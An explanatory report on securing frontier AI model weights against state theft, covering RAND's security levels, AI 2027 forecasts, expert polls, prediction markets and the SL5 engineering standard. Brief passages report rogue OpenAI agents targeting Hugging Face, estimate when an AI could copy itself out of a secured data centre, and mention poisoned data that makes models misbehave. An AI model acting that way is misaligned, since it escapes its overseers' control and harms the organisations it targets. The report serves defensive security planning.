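# Will AI labs be secure before states can use AI to steal their models?

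## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and they mostly sell access over the internet while keeping the model itself on servers they control. Governments are now interested in those servers, because a model that can find flaws in software or speed up research is as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to its owner. Protecting the servers against the most capable states would take years of construction, procurement and hiring. Meanwhile, the hacking skill of AI models, which those states can also use, has risen sharply within single model generations.

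The model's weights need the most protection. A language model is a very long calculation performed on text that software has turned into numbers, and the weights are the learned numbers that determine its result. Training repeatedly adjusts them using enormous amounts of data. The trained model's abilities are stored in a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the owner's help.

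### What a stolen copy transfers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, supplied most of the vocabulary in this field. It explains why a thief would want a model's weights by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting data and research. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These are 2024 prices. A thief would also need chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

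*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for a new purpose). A model refuses dangerous requests largely because it was trained to, so further training can remove those refusals. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and cannot get the copy back. RAND already counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

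Misusing a model through an account differs from stealing it because the model stays under the company's control, so the company can monitor the traffic, block requests and close the account. Anthropic based one study of hacking misuse on 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found and that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It could not have monitored, blocked or shut down a stolen copy running in a foreign data centre in this way.

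Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, falls somewhere between the two. It copies some of the model's abilities without taking the weights. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had used distillation to draw billions of tokens from American models since 2024. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the largest campaign Anthropic has measured peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, but a campaign on that scale is conspicuous and yields an imitation rather than the model itself, which a state would get by copying the weights.

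Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make copying easier to spot or block. How much this helps the defender depends on how tightly a lab restricts outgoing traffic. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, considers a theft of about two terabytes in a month. That is roughly six megabits per second, about the rate of a high-definition video stream and far less than an ordinary data centre continuously sends out.

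Labs hold other secrets worth stealing, especially the research ideas that make models cheaper or better. These ideas can leak in a conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate their security on a separate scale. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its ideas. "SL" (Security Level) on its own refers to weights.

### RAND's scale

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and systems by Security Level, from SL1 to SL5. A system can probably stop an attacker whose OC number matches its SL number.

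| Attacker | Budget | Team | Duration | Example | Security Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Up to $1,000 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Up to $10,000 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
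| OC3 | Up to $1 million | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee, industrial spy | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Up to $10 million | 100 people with varied expertise | One year | Routine operation by an intelligence agency | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
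| OC5 | Up to $1 billion | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | One of the few operations a top state ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority state operations |

The levels describe operations, so the same country can run operations at two different levels. Leading states run OC4 operations routinely, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a few targets.

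An OC3 team of ten professionals working for several months puts in a few person-years of labour, while an OC4 team puts in about a hundred and an OC5 team thousands. The OC4 attackers that SL4 is meant to stop also have advantages that money cannot easily buy. A state can give its operatives legal cover, tap communications networks and use infrastructure it built for other purposes. It may also hold a stock of zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. A defender at SL3 can still rely heavily on well-maintained software. At SL4, according to RAND, the critical protections must be in hardware, and the number of independent security layers rises from two to four.

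SL5 doubles the layers again, to eight, and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when they are in production use. The OC5 attacker may have spent decades building access before the operation begins, and can tailor research and tools to a single company. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND also defines SL5 less confidently than SL4, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it faces but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

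"Most" is a weak standard when attackers can try again. Dean uses a stricter test, under which a lab holds a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker to steal the weights in under two months. But if ten such attempts each had an independent 5% chance of success, the lab would stop all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Real attempts are not independent, since a lab learns from the failed attempts it detects and an attacker learns from all of them, but the calculation shows why a state's ability to mount many operations matters nearly as much as the quality of any one.

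### Where the levels come from

RAND built the scale from expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including information-security officials from government, senior security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-in. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

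The experts then helped to score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack on an average technology company with only commonplace defences. Any vector that scored above 1 for a class of attacker needed a countermeasure at the matching Security Level. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

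This method is sensible when most state operations never become public, but the table looks more precise than it is. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but agreed least about the top two levels, which matter most for state theft. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

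No one certifies that a lab meets a given level. RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed protocols for auditing AI companies as something the field needed to develop, and the leaders and experts consulted for it ranked the task seventh in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, which the paper discloses. Another RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, and found that a working regime needs written requirements, verification, enforcement and an institution able to run it. For AI weights, the written requirements exist in draft. A company or outside forecaster that places a lab at SL2 or SL3 is judging it against a benchmark, and two competent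 assessors could disagree.

### Why the attacker levels move

RAND defines each class of attacker by comparison. An OC4 operation, for example, is roughly comparable to 100 skilled people working for a year, so a smaller team using AI could also carry one out. If AI agents let ten professionals do the technical work of a hundred, a criminal group can mount something close to an OC4 intrusion on an OC3 budget, and a state that already employs a hundred can run several such intrusions at once. A lab that was safe against ten professionals is then less safe, even though its guards, software and staff haven't changed. RAND allowed for this by noting that its scores recorded "current feasibility", meaning feasibility in 2024.

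There are signs that AI has begun to substitute for hacking expertise. In an earlier study, human participants almost always failed the harder problems in a set of hacking exercises, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 publicly available AI agents could solve every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no defenders, so the results show that expertise has become cheap but are much weaker evidence about attacks on a guarded lab. Anthropic (2026) reached a similar view from real misuse of its models, writing that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

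The gap between criminal gangs and states has not fully closed. An AI agent cannot give a gang diplomatic cover or a tap on an undersea cable, and it does not easily replace an employee whom an intelligence service has spent years cultivating. States already have these things, but they have lacked skilled people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives the difficulty of assembling expert-level capacity as one reason why sophisticated attacks at scale have been rare. If so, AI would help states more than criminals to steal weights, because it eases the shortage that holds states back. This is only an inference, and the modelling to date does not settle it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, but did not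 find that it consistently helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. The paper warns against relying on its exact figures.

Defenders can use the same tools. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favour defence on balance, because AI is good at detection and poor at deception. If that is right, a lab's defences could improve faster than its attackers do, provided it adopts the tools in time.

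### Two dates and the interval between them

We need to compare two dates, the security date and the offence date. The security date is when a lab could withstand a given class of state attacker. It has to be specified for a particular security level, since a lab might be able to withstand routine state operations (SL4) years before it could withstand a top-priority one (SL5). The offence date is when a state can first use AI to breach the lab's defences as they stand at that time. If the offence date comes first, the time between the two dates is the exposed interval. Suppose a state's AI could breach a lab from January 2028 and the lab reached the necessary level in July 2029. The exposed interval would be eighteen months. If the lab had reached that level in 2027, there would be no exposed interval.

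The phrase "as it then stands" links the two dates. Each improvement a lab makes towards its target delays the offence date somewhat, even if the target is still years away. A security date can also lapse, because a lab that meets SL4 against one year's attackers may fall short against the next year's.

A determined state may not need AI to steal a model. RAND wrote in 2024 that standard industry methods could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a capable, determined state. A lab below SL5 was thus open to an OC5 operation before any AI model could hack well. But such operations are few, and a state has many other uses for its best thousand people. For the richest attackers, then, the offence date matters more as the point when theft takes few enough resources to attempt routinely than as the point when it first becomes possible.

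The length of time between the two dates matters as much as which comes first. A six-week period of exposure would be shorter than the attempt in Dean's test, but two years would leave time for a year-long OC4 operation to fail and for the same team to start again.

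## Forecasts and expert polls on both timetables

Few people have forecast both when AI labs will be secure and when states will be able to use AI to steal their models. The most detailed attempt is Dean's supplement to AI 2027, a scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025. The scenario follows two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, to the end of 2027, when OpenBrain's best AI speeds up AI research a thousandfold. Dean estimates each company's security level and hacking skill at six dates, some of which have now passed.

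### The dated path to SL5

Dean's test for a security level is 95% protection against a two-month theft attempt. A lab can raise its level partly by closing fast outgoing connections, since copying a ten-terabyte model at five terabytes a month takes two months. Dean considered closing these connections the main challenge of SL3. Closing them gives less protection if models get smaller, and Dean expects models to shrink from ten terabytes to five during 2027.

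In December 2024 Dean placed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, mainly because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights every day, any of whom might steal them. Dean thought Google might already be at SL3, and expected little to change in 2025 because broad access to the weights helped research. In the forecast, models become useful enough in AI research during 2026 to make a six-month lead over China worth guarding, and OpenBrain reaches SL3. China still steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The US government discovers the theft within a month and intervenes, and OpenBrain reaches SL4 by August and SL5 by December 2027. Dean estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months with top-priority government help.

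For the attackers, Dean uses a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a five-person team of top professionals.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's security level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 10 min | 50 min | 5 h | 24 h | 400 h | 200,000 h |
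| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 6 min | 12 min | 2 h | 10 h | 100 h | 4,000 h |

The figures up to 2026 come from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The slowest problem took the fastest human team 25 hours. Competition problems always have a solution, but Dean assumed that a team doing real work would try about five approaches before one succeeded, and so converted a perfect Cybench score into a horizon of 25 ÷ 5 = 5 hours. Because Cybench cannot measure progress beyond a perfect score, Dean extended the curve using the scenario's multiplier for the speed of AI research, which rises from 2 to 1,000 during 2027. The last three columns are therefore a forecast about AI research in general, converted into hours of hacking.

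In this scenario, China steals the model when its own AI has a time horizon of somewhere between two and ten hours. AI at that level is useful, but the theft succeeds mainly because a strong intelligence service is attacking a lab at SL3, a security level that is not meant to stop such a service. The forecast therefore dates the theft but gives little reason to think that AI made it possible.

### What the security professionals answered

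Dean drew on two anonymous polls. The first had 27 respondents at an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Of these, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen (63%) agreed that no company would achieve SL5 without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help. Fifteen (56%) doubted that a whole frontier AI effort could reach SL5 in under six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget above $100 billion.

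These percentages are shares of respondents. Someone who thinks a theft is 55% likely and someone who thinks it is 95% likely would both have agreed with the first statement, so the 78% figure is not an estimate of the chance of theft.

The second poll, on a video call on 23 January 2025, did ask for probabilities, but only about ten people took part. They gave a 41.5% chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's large data-centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. If any state stole a frontier model's weights from the United States in 2027, they gave a 46.9% chance that the American government would find out within a month. They gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 carefully selected researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. With so few participants, these estimates are less precise than the decimal places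 suggest. If they are averages, one person moving from 20% to 80% would shift the result by about six points.

Dean then adjusted the answers to fit the scenario. He turned the 41.5% into a forecast of SL5 at the end of 2027, because AI and government involvement both advance faster in the scenario than the participants may have assumed. He turned the 46.9% into detection within a month. This is legitimate, since a scenario has to pick one outcome at each fork, but the people polled thought SL5 by that date less likely than not. The two adjustments are also linked, because the government gets involved when the theft is discovered. Without that discovery, it would have less reason to hurry and SL5 would come later.

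The group estimated that an AI doing research inside an SL4 data centre could copy itself out once it could solve hacking problems that take a top team about 300 days. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI reaches that skill level around October 2027. An outside attacker would start with much less access, so the estimate is at best a rough guide to when a state's AI could break into such a data centre.

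### The forecast against late 2026

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That summer the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to roughly 70–90%, after dropping some old predictions and changing some measures. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, the group's dates for AI that can replace human programmers moved later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. Neither grading gives a new date for SL4 or SL5.

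AI became good at hacking earlier than the AI 2027 scenario expected. In February the AI Futures Project judged that AI was already a very strong assistant to human hackers, but the group could not tell how good it was alone. By April Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of zero-days autonomously. The scenario had expected this of OpenBrain's AI in early 2027, so *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counts it as about a year ahead of schedule. The tracker, a record of 53 predictions kept by one person unconnected with the AI 2027 team, finds that security risks have tended to arrive early while most capability predictions have run late. Finding software flaws is only one part of breaking into a guarded lab. The five-hour horizon forecast for December 2026 is also hard to check because it refers to real work by elite teams.

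The forecast that the leading labs would stay near SL2 through 2025 appears to have held. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), still compared many labs' security with that of a university or a startup. The scenario put China six months behind the American frontier, which also looks about right. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a measured gap of about four months, though its authors suspect the true gap is larger because they doubted that China had a model equal to Mythos Preview.

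The scenario had OpenBrain reaching SL3 during 2026, and real labs are probably behind that schedule. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve the rating, since neither was secure against current AI agents. It allowed that their security might be better for the weights alone, which is what Dean's scale measures. The scenario also had China beginning to merge its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. That prediction has clearly slipped, as the update found no sign of a merger.

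It is too early to judge the theft itself, the speed of its discovery, or the steps to SL4 and SL5. A crude adjustment is to stretch the whole scenario to the measured pace, 70–90% of the original speed, which moves the theft to between spring and late 2027 and SL5 to between spring 2028 and early 2029. But attack skill is ahead of the scenario's schedule and the labs' security is behind it. If that continues, the labs will be exposed for longer than stretching everything equally implies. The main reservation is that the early skill belonged to an American company's model, which a foreign state could not simply download.

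### Where the five years come from

The best-known estimate for SL5 is much older than the scenario. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND study that defined the levels, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". They gave five years as an example, without a range. It is plausible given the measures they had in mind, which include completely isolated research networks and new hardware that would hold the weights while still answering users' requests. They thought labs could carry out most of the more urgent measures within about a year.

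The five years would end in 2029 only if the work had begun in May 2024. Nevo and colleagues doubted that it would begin without outside prompting, so the estimate is better understood as a duration than as a date.

In February 2024, when RAND had published only a short interim report, Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* passed on RAND's suggestion that the research might take as long as five years. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team and discussed the problem with RAND's researchers, admitted to not knowing enough to judge that figure. Ladish also guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a company at a serious disadvantage if its competitors didn't pay for it too.

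In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, RAND's lead author, wrote that the United States was still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and called for a government-led effort over two to three years. This would create the option of SL5, with tools and pilot facilities ready in case a model became important enough to need them. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The plan would therefore deliver less than the five-year one, and it assumes public funding, which the 2024 estimate did not. Thiergart and colleagues' target of 2028 or 2029 falls in the same range.

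### Experts and companies on the threat

Expert statements about attackers are vaguer. The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable in Washington on 17 July 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and helped fund the event. About fifty people from government, industry and academia broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental. Phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws still worked, so criminals had little reason to change. That reasoning applies less well to a state that wants one file from one well-guarded company. Some participants expected AI to help defenders close software flaws faster than attackers could find them, which would push attackers towards deceiving people instead. A lab with a thousand employees near the model weights would still be vulnerable to that.

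The participants gave no dates and took no vote to show how many held each view. Their assessment was six months old when the Federation of American Scientists published it in January 2026, and its authors noted that AI agents had improved quickly in the meantime.

By the following summer, some of the companies closest to the technology sounded much more worried. OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". It had nearly 130 signatories (SecurityWeek, *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*), including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The letter followed several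 breaches involving advanced models. In one, OpenAI's own agents went rogue in July and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*).

The letter is useful evidence of what the companies expected, but it has little bearing on when AI labs will be secure. It concerns hospitals, water plants and other public services, and attaches no probabilities to its warning. The tasks it sets for frontier AI companies include funding, training, monitoring and giving defenders access to their models, but do not include protecting their own weights. Many signatories sell AI or security products, which the letter urges other organisations to adopt.

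### Betting on a disclosed theft

On the prediction market site Manifold, people bet play money on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. The odds were 41% in May 2026, but only 36 people had traded, and a single bet of 78 units of play money had just moved the odds from 43.3% to 39.6%. Two traders who bet against a disclosure and explained their reasoning put the chance at 18% and about 25%. Another Manifold market, on whether someone would publicly blame a Russian actor for such a theft before 2030, stood at 50% in December 2025, but it had only three traders, too few for that figure to mean much as a forecast.

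The forecasting site Metaculus has a narrower question, on whether it will be confirmed before 2027 that the rogue agents in the Hugging Face incident copied any OpenAI weights. In September 2026, the question's 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) goes further than any of these, predicting that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. The prediction will be graded in 2027 and has no stated probability. The report's editors count 33 of their 69 past predictions (48%) as hits, but those covered topics ranging from chip companies to video games, so the rate can't simply be applied to weight theft.

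| Source | Date made | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | May 2024 | Authors' example | Measures against top states may take five years, so 2029 at the earliest on that figure |
| Berkeley workshop poll | November 2024 | 27 answers | 78% agree that a state will most likely steal US weights before 2030 |
| Online workshop poll | January 2025 | About 10 people | 41.5% chance of SL5 at a Stargate-sized cluster before 2028 |
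| Dean | April 2025 | Scenario, informed by the two polls | Theft in early 2027, SL5 in December 2027 |
| Nevo | 2025 | Policy proposal | Option of SL5 after a two- to three-year government sprint |
| Federation of American Scientists | July 2025, published January 2026 | Roundtable of about 50 experts | No date; attackers' use of AI incremental so far |
| Thiergart and colleagues | May 2026 | Engineering target | SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 |
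| Manifold | May 2026 | Play-money market, 36 traders | 41% chance of a disclosed theft before 2027 |
| OpenAI and co-signatories | August 2026 | Open letter | Far more AI-enabled attacks "in the coming months" |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | 14 forecasters | 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the July incident took OpenAI weights |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | Editors' prediction | AI-led theft of complete weights, graded in 2027 |

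### How much independent evidence there is

The dates for SL5 cluster between late 2027 and 2029, but they come from a small circle of people. They all use RAND's levels. Dean polled people who attend AI security workshops, who presumably tend to take the danger seriously. One Manifold trader cited the AI 2027 security forecast of a theft in early 2027 as a reason to bet against one in 2026. The agreement among these sources is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent sources would be.

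Many of the forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Nevo was arguing for a large public programme, and a scenario like AI 2027 gets more attention if it is alarming. Yet these incentives do not explain the dates very well. The most dramatic source has the earliest date for SL5, because Dean assumes that defenders will also have AI with superhuman hacking skill. If AI progress is slower, that date would move back, but the date of the theft may not move back as far, because the theft does not require such AI.

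Theft is also much harder to score than the other predictions. Ladish points out that most of the targets listed in leaked American intelligence records never appear in public disclosures. A market on disclosed theft resolves yes only if a theft happens, the lab notices and the lab admits it. Suppose the chance of a theft in some period is 40%, labs notice half of all thefts, and they announce half of those they notice. The chance of a disclosed theft is then only 10%. On the same assumptions, Manifold's 41% would require an impossible 164% chance of theft, so either its traders expected labs to notice and announce far more thefts or the price was too high. A year with no announced theft would also be weak evidence that none occurred. On these assumptions, it should lower a 40% estimate of the chance of theft only to about 33%.

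## Engineering plans and how long each part takes

Most forecasters who said SL5 was years away did not list the work it would require. The most detailed list comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025 to work out how AI companies could withstand attacks by the most capable states. About 100 people do its technical work, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its SL5 Standard, which is still a preliminary draft.

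The draft has 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families such as personnel security and supply chain risk. A lab would need many more, because the standard is an overlay, a set of additions to the catalogue of controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to adopt most of the government's existing high-security controls as well. They first published the controls with long lead times, meaning the time from deciding to adopt a control until it works. They expect lead times of years for buildings, chips and vetted staff.

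The Task Force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a lab activate it within six months of choosing to. It has also put the activation time at three to six months, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and at one to three months, in its profile of Thiergart. The six-month figure is therefore a goal and not an estimate. It also assumes that the slow work is already complete. A lab might move its best model into shielded buildings in six months if it already had the buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff, but not if it had none of these.

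The standard is mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more inside the company than as a product, which would make it easier for the lab to accept a network with no outside connections. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably be close to doing AI research by itself before any lab reaches SL5. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart wanted the whole effort finished in one to two years and thought the field was "probably about three years late".

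### What has to start early

The standard puts a lab's most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, including the internet. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the machines that need direct access to the weights. These machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write or try out programs on them. Researchers work in the outer part of the network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments.

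All of this must be inside shielded rooms. Computers give off faint radio signals and disturb their own power supply, and a skilled attacker nearby can sometimes recover data from either. The standard uses the American construction rules for rooms that hold the most secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous enclosure, normally without windows, and pipes, ducts and cables must enter without breaking the seal. Racks that process the weights need an extra 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

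Thiergart and colleagues don't say how long construction would take. They want the shielding designed into the building from the start, because adding it to a working data centre would mean rebuilding walls, power and cooling around running machines. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also argues that building security in from the outset is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary.

Some existing buildings might still be usable. Nevo wants the government to assess which of its own and companies' facilities could be converted. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) looks at adding protection against leaked signals to an existing data centre, as part of checking compliance with future AI treaties. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two companies would run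 an AI cloud inside data centres already approved for secret intelligence work. Such sites might hold a finished model, but training a frontier model takes far more power and space.

The chips are harder to change than the buildings. A lab can encrypt its weights in storage, but Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, because methods for calculating on encrypted data are still too slow. The standard therefore calls for an AI chip that protects the weights even from the server that houses it. The chip must control access to its own memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and refuse to run unsigned code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and Nvidia does not claim that they stop physical attacks.

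Designers have to include these features before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say only that this takes "years", and labs can't add circuits to chips they have already bought. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, encrypts data across a whole rack. That would close one gap, but it doesn't show that the chip can keep out a compromised server or a thief with a microscope. Labs could solve one remaining problem themselves. An attacker might chain together several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. A lab could prevent this by running only a small set of programs that it has checked in combination, though this would make its software more complicated.

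The standard sorts staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the shielded rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a visiting repair engineer, needs a top-tier escort, so before each site opens, a lab has to vet enough top-tier staff to cover every shift there. Candidates fill in a private version of the US security clearance form, and those for the top two tiers also go through interviews, as do their references.

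These measures are meant to stop spies and employees whom a foreign state has bribed or threatened. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can do this alone, because it can use only records that private employers may lawfully see. Yet Thiergart thinks the government's own clearance process is too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not American citizens. Nevo suggests exemptions from employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Nobody estimates how long any of this would take. A lab could start vetting late, but that would not undo any copying an employee had already done.

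Supply chain controls also have to begin before the equipment arrives, because someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. Under the standard, labs should keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security requirements to subcontractors, test a sample of AI chips and inspect critical parts, for instance by X-ray. Labs should write these requirements into purchase contracts, but they may struggle to get suppliers to agree because so few companies make the main components. Thiergart thought there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicted that China would quietly slow deliveries of generators and transformers.

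### Whether training can span several sites

As a last line of defence, the standard requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure, but if copying a five-terabyte model had to take five years, the limit would be about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 8,000 tokens of text. About 160 people could then receive answers simultaneously at 50 tokens a second each, which might suit a research group but not a public chatbot. A lab could serve more people by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

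Installing the limiting hardware probably doesn't take years, but reorganising a lab's work around it may, because companies sometimes train one model at several sites at once. Each site trains on different data, then exchanges updates with the others to keep their copies of the model the same. Without compression, an update contains one number for every weight, so it is about as big as the model. A connection fast enough for this kind of training is therefore also fast enough for a thief to copy the model. Under the limit in the example, one such update would take five years to send.

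The standard confines each weight enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives under physical guard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. As a speculative example, they suggest training in which sites exchange drives once a day. It is unknown whether this would work for a frontier model.

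For the less sensitive outer network, they allow long-distance links between sites if the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. They are unsure that even several such devices would protect the traffic from a top state. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), quotes a NIST warning that attackers can target the connections between data centres and intercept their traffic.

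Whether sites can be linked securely is the most important of the standard's open questions, because it determines what a lab should build. If secure links are possible, the lab can protect several medium-sized sites and train across them. If they aren't, it needs one site big enough for its largest training run, and it has to choose that site years in advance, while the number of data centres in use keeps growing.

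Other problems are harder to schedule. The standard requires labs to quarantine all outside data until they have screened it for hidden attacks, such as text that teaches a model to misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's screening methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker and that the field needs breakthroughs. Attackers would use poisoned data mainly for sabotage, but a compromised model could also help smuggle out weights. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether certification by a lab's own security chief, as the draft proposes, would mean much, since a government agency normally certifies secret facilities.

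### A data centre for finished models

A data center that runs finished models (inference) but doesn't train new ones avoids many of these difficulties. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for one that would meet SL5.

The design divides the system into compartments that can exchange data only through a few defined channels. An attacker who takes over the compartment that receives users' questions has no direct route to the one that holds the weights. The compartments are connected by data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. Questions could go in through one diode and answers could come out through another.

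The outgoing diode still lets data out, so the designers need to be sure that only answers can pass through it. They rely on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. These proofs become much harder as a component grows, so the design gives each part as few features as possible. Gekker and colleagues make a similar case for keeping weights in a purpose-built device, which would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip and so might be easier to verify.

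*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026, shows how severe this simplification can be. Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses that an AI data centre has to prevent, then cut every step and feature it could do without. This left custom equipment, fixed software and no networking. Few goods would enter the building, hardly anyone would work there, and users would have to accept delays and interruptions. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, labs would gain little from upgrading their existing data centres. Their conclusion also raises doubts about the SL5 Standard, which has to accommodate the messier work of training.

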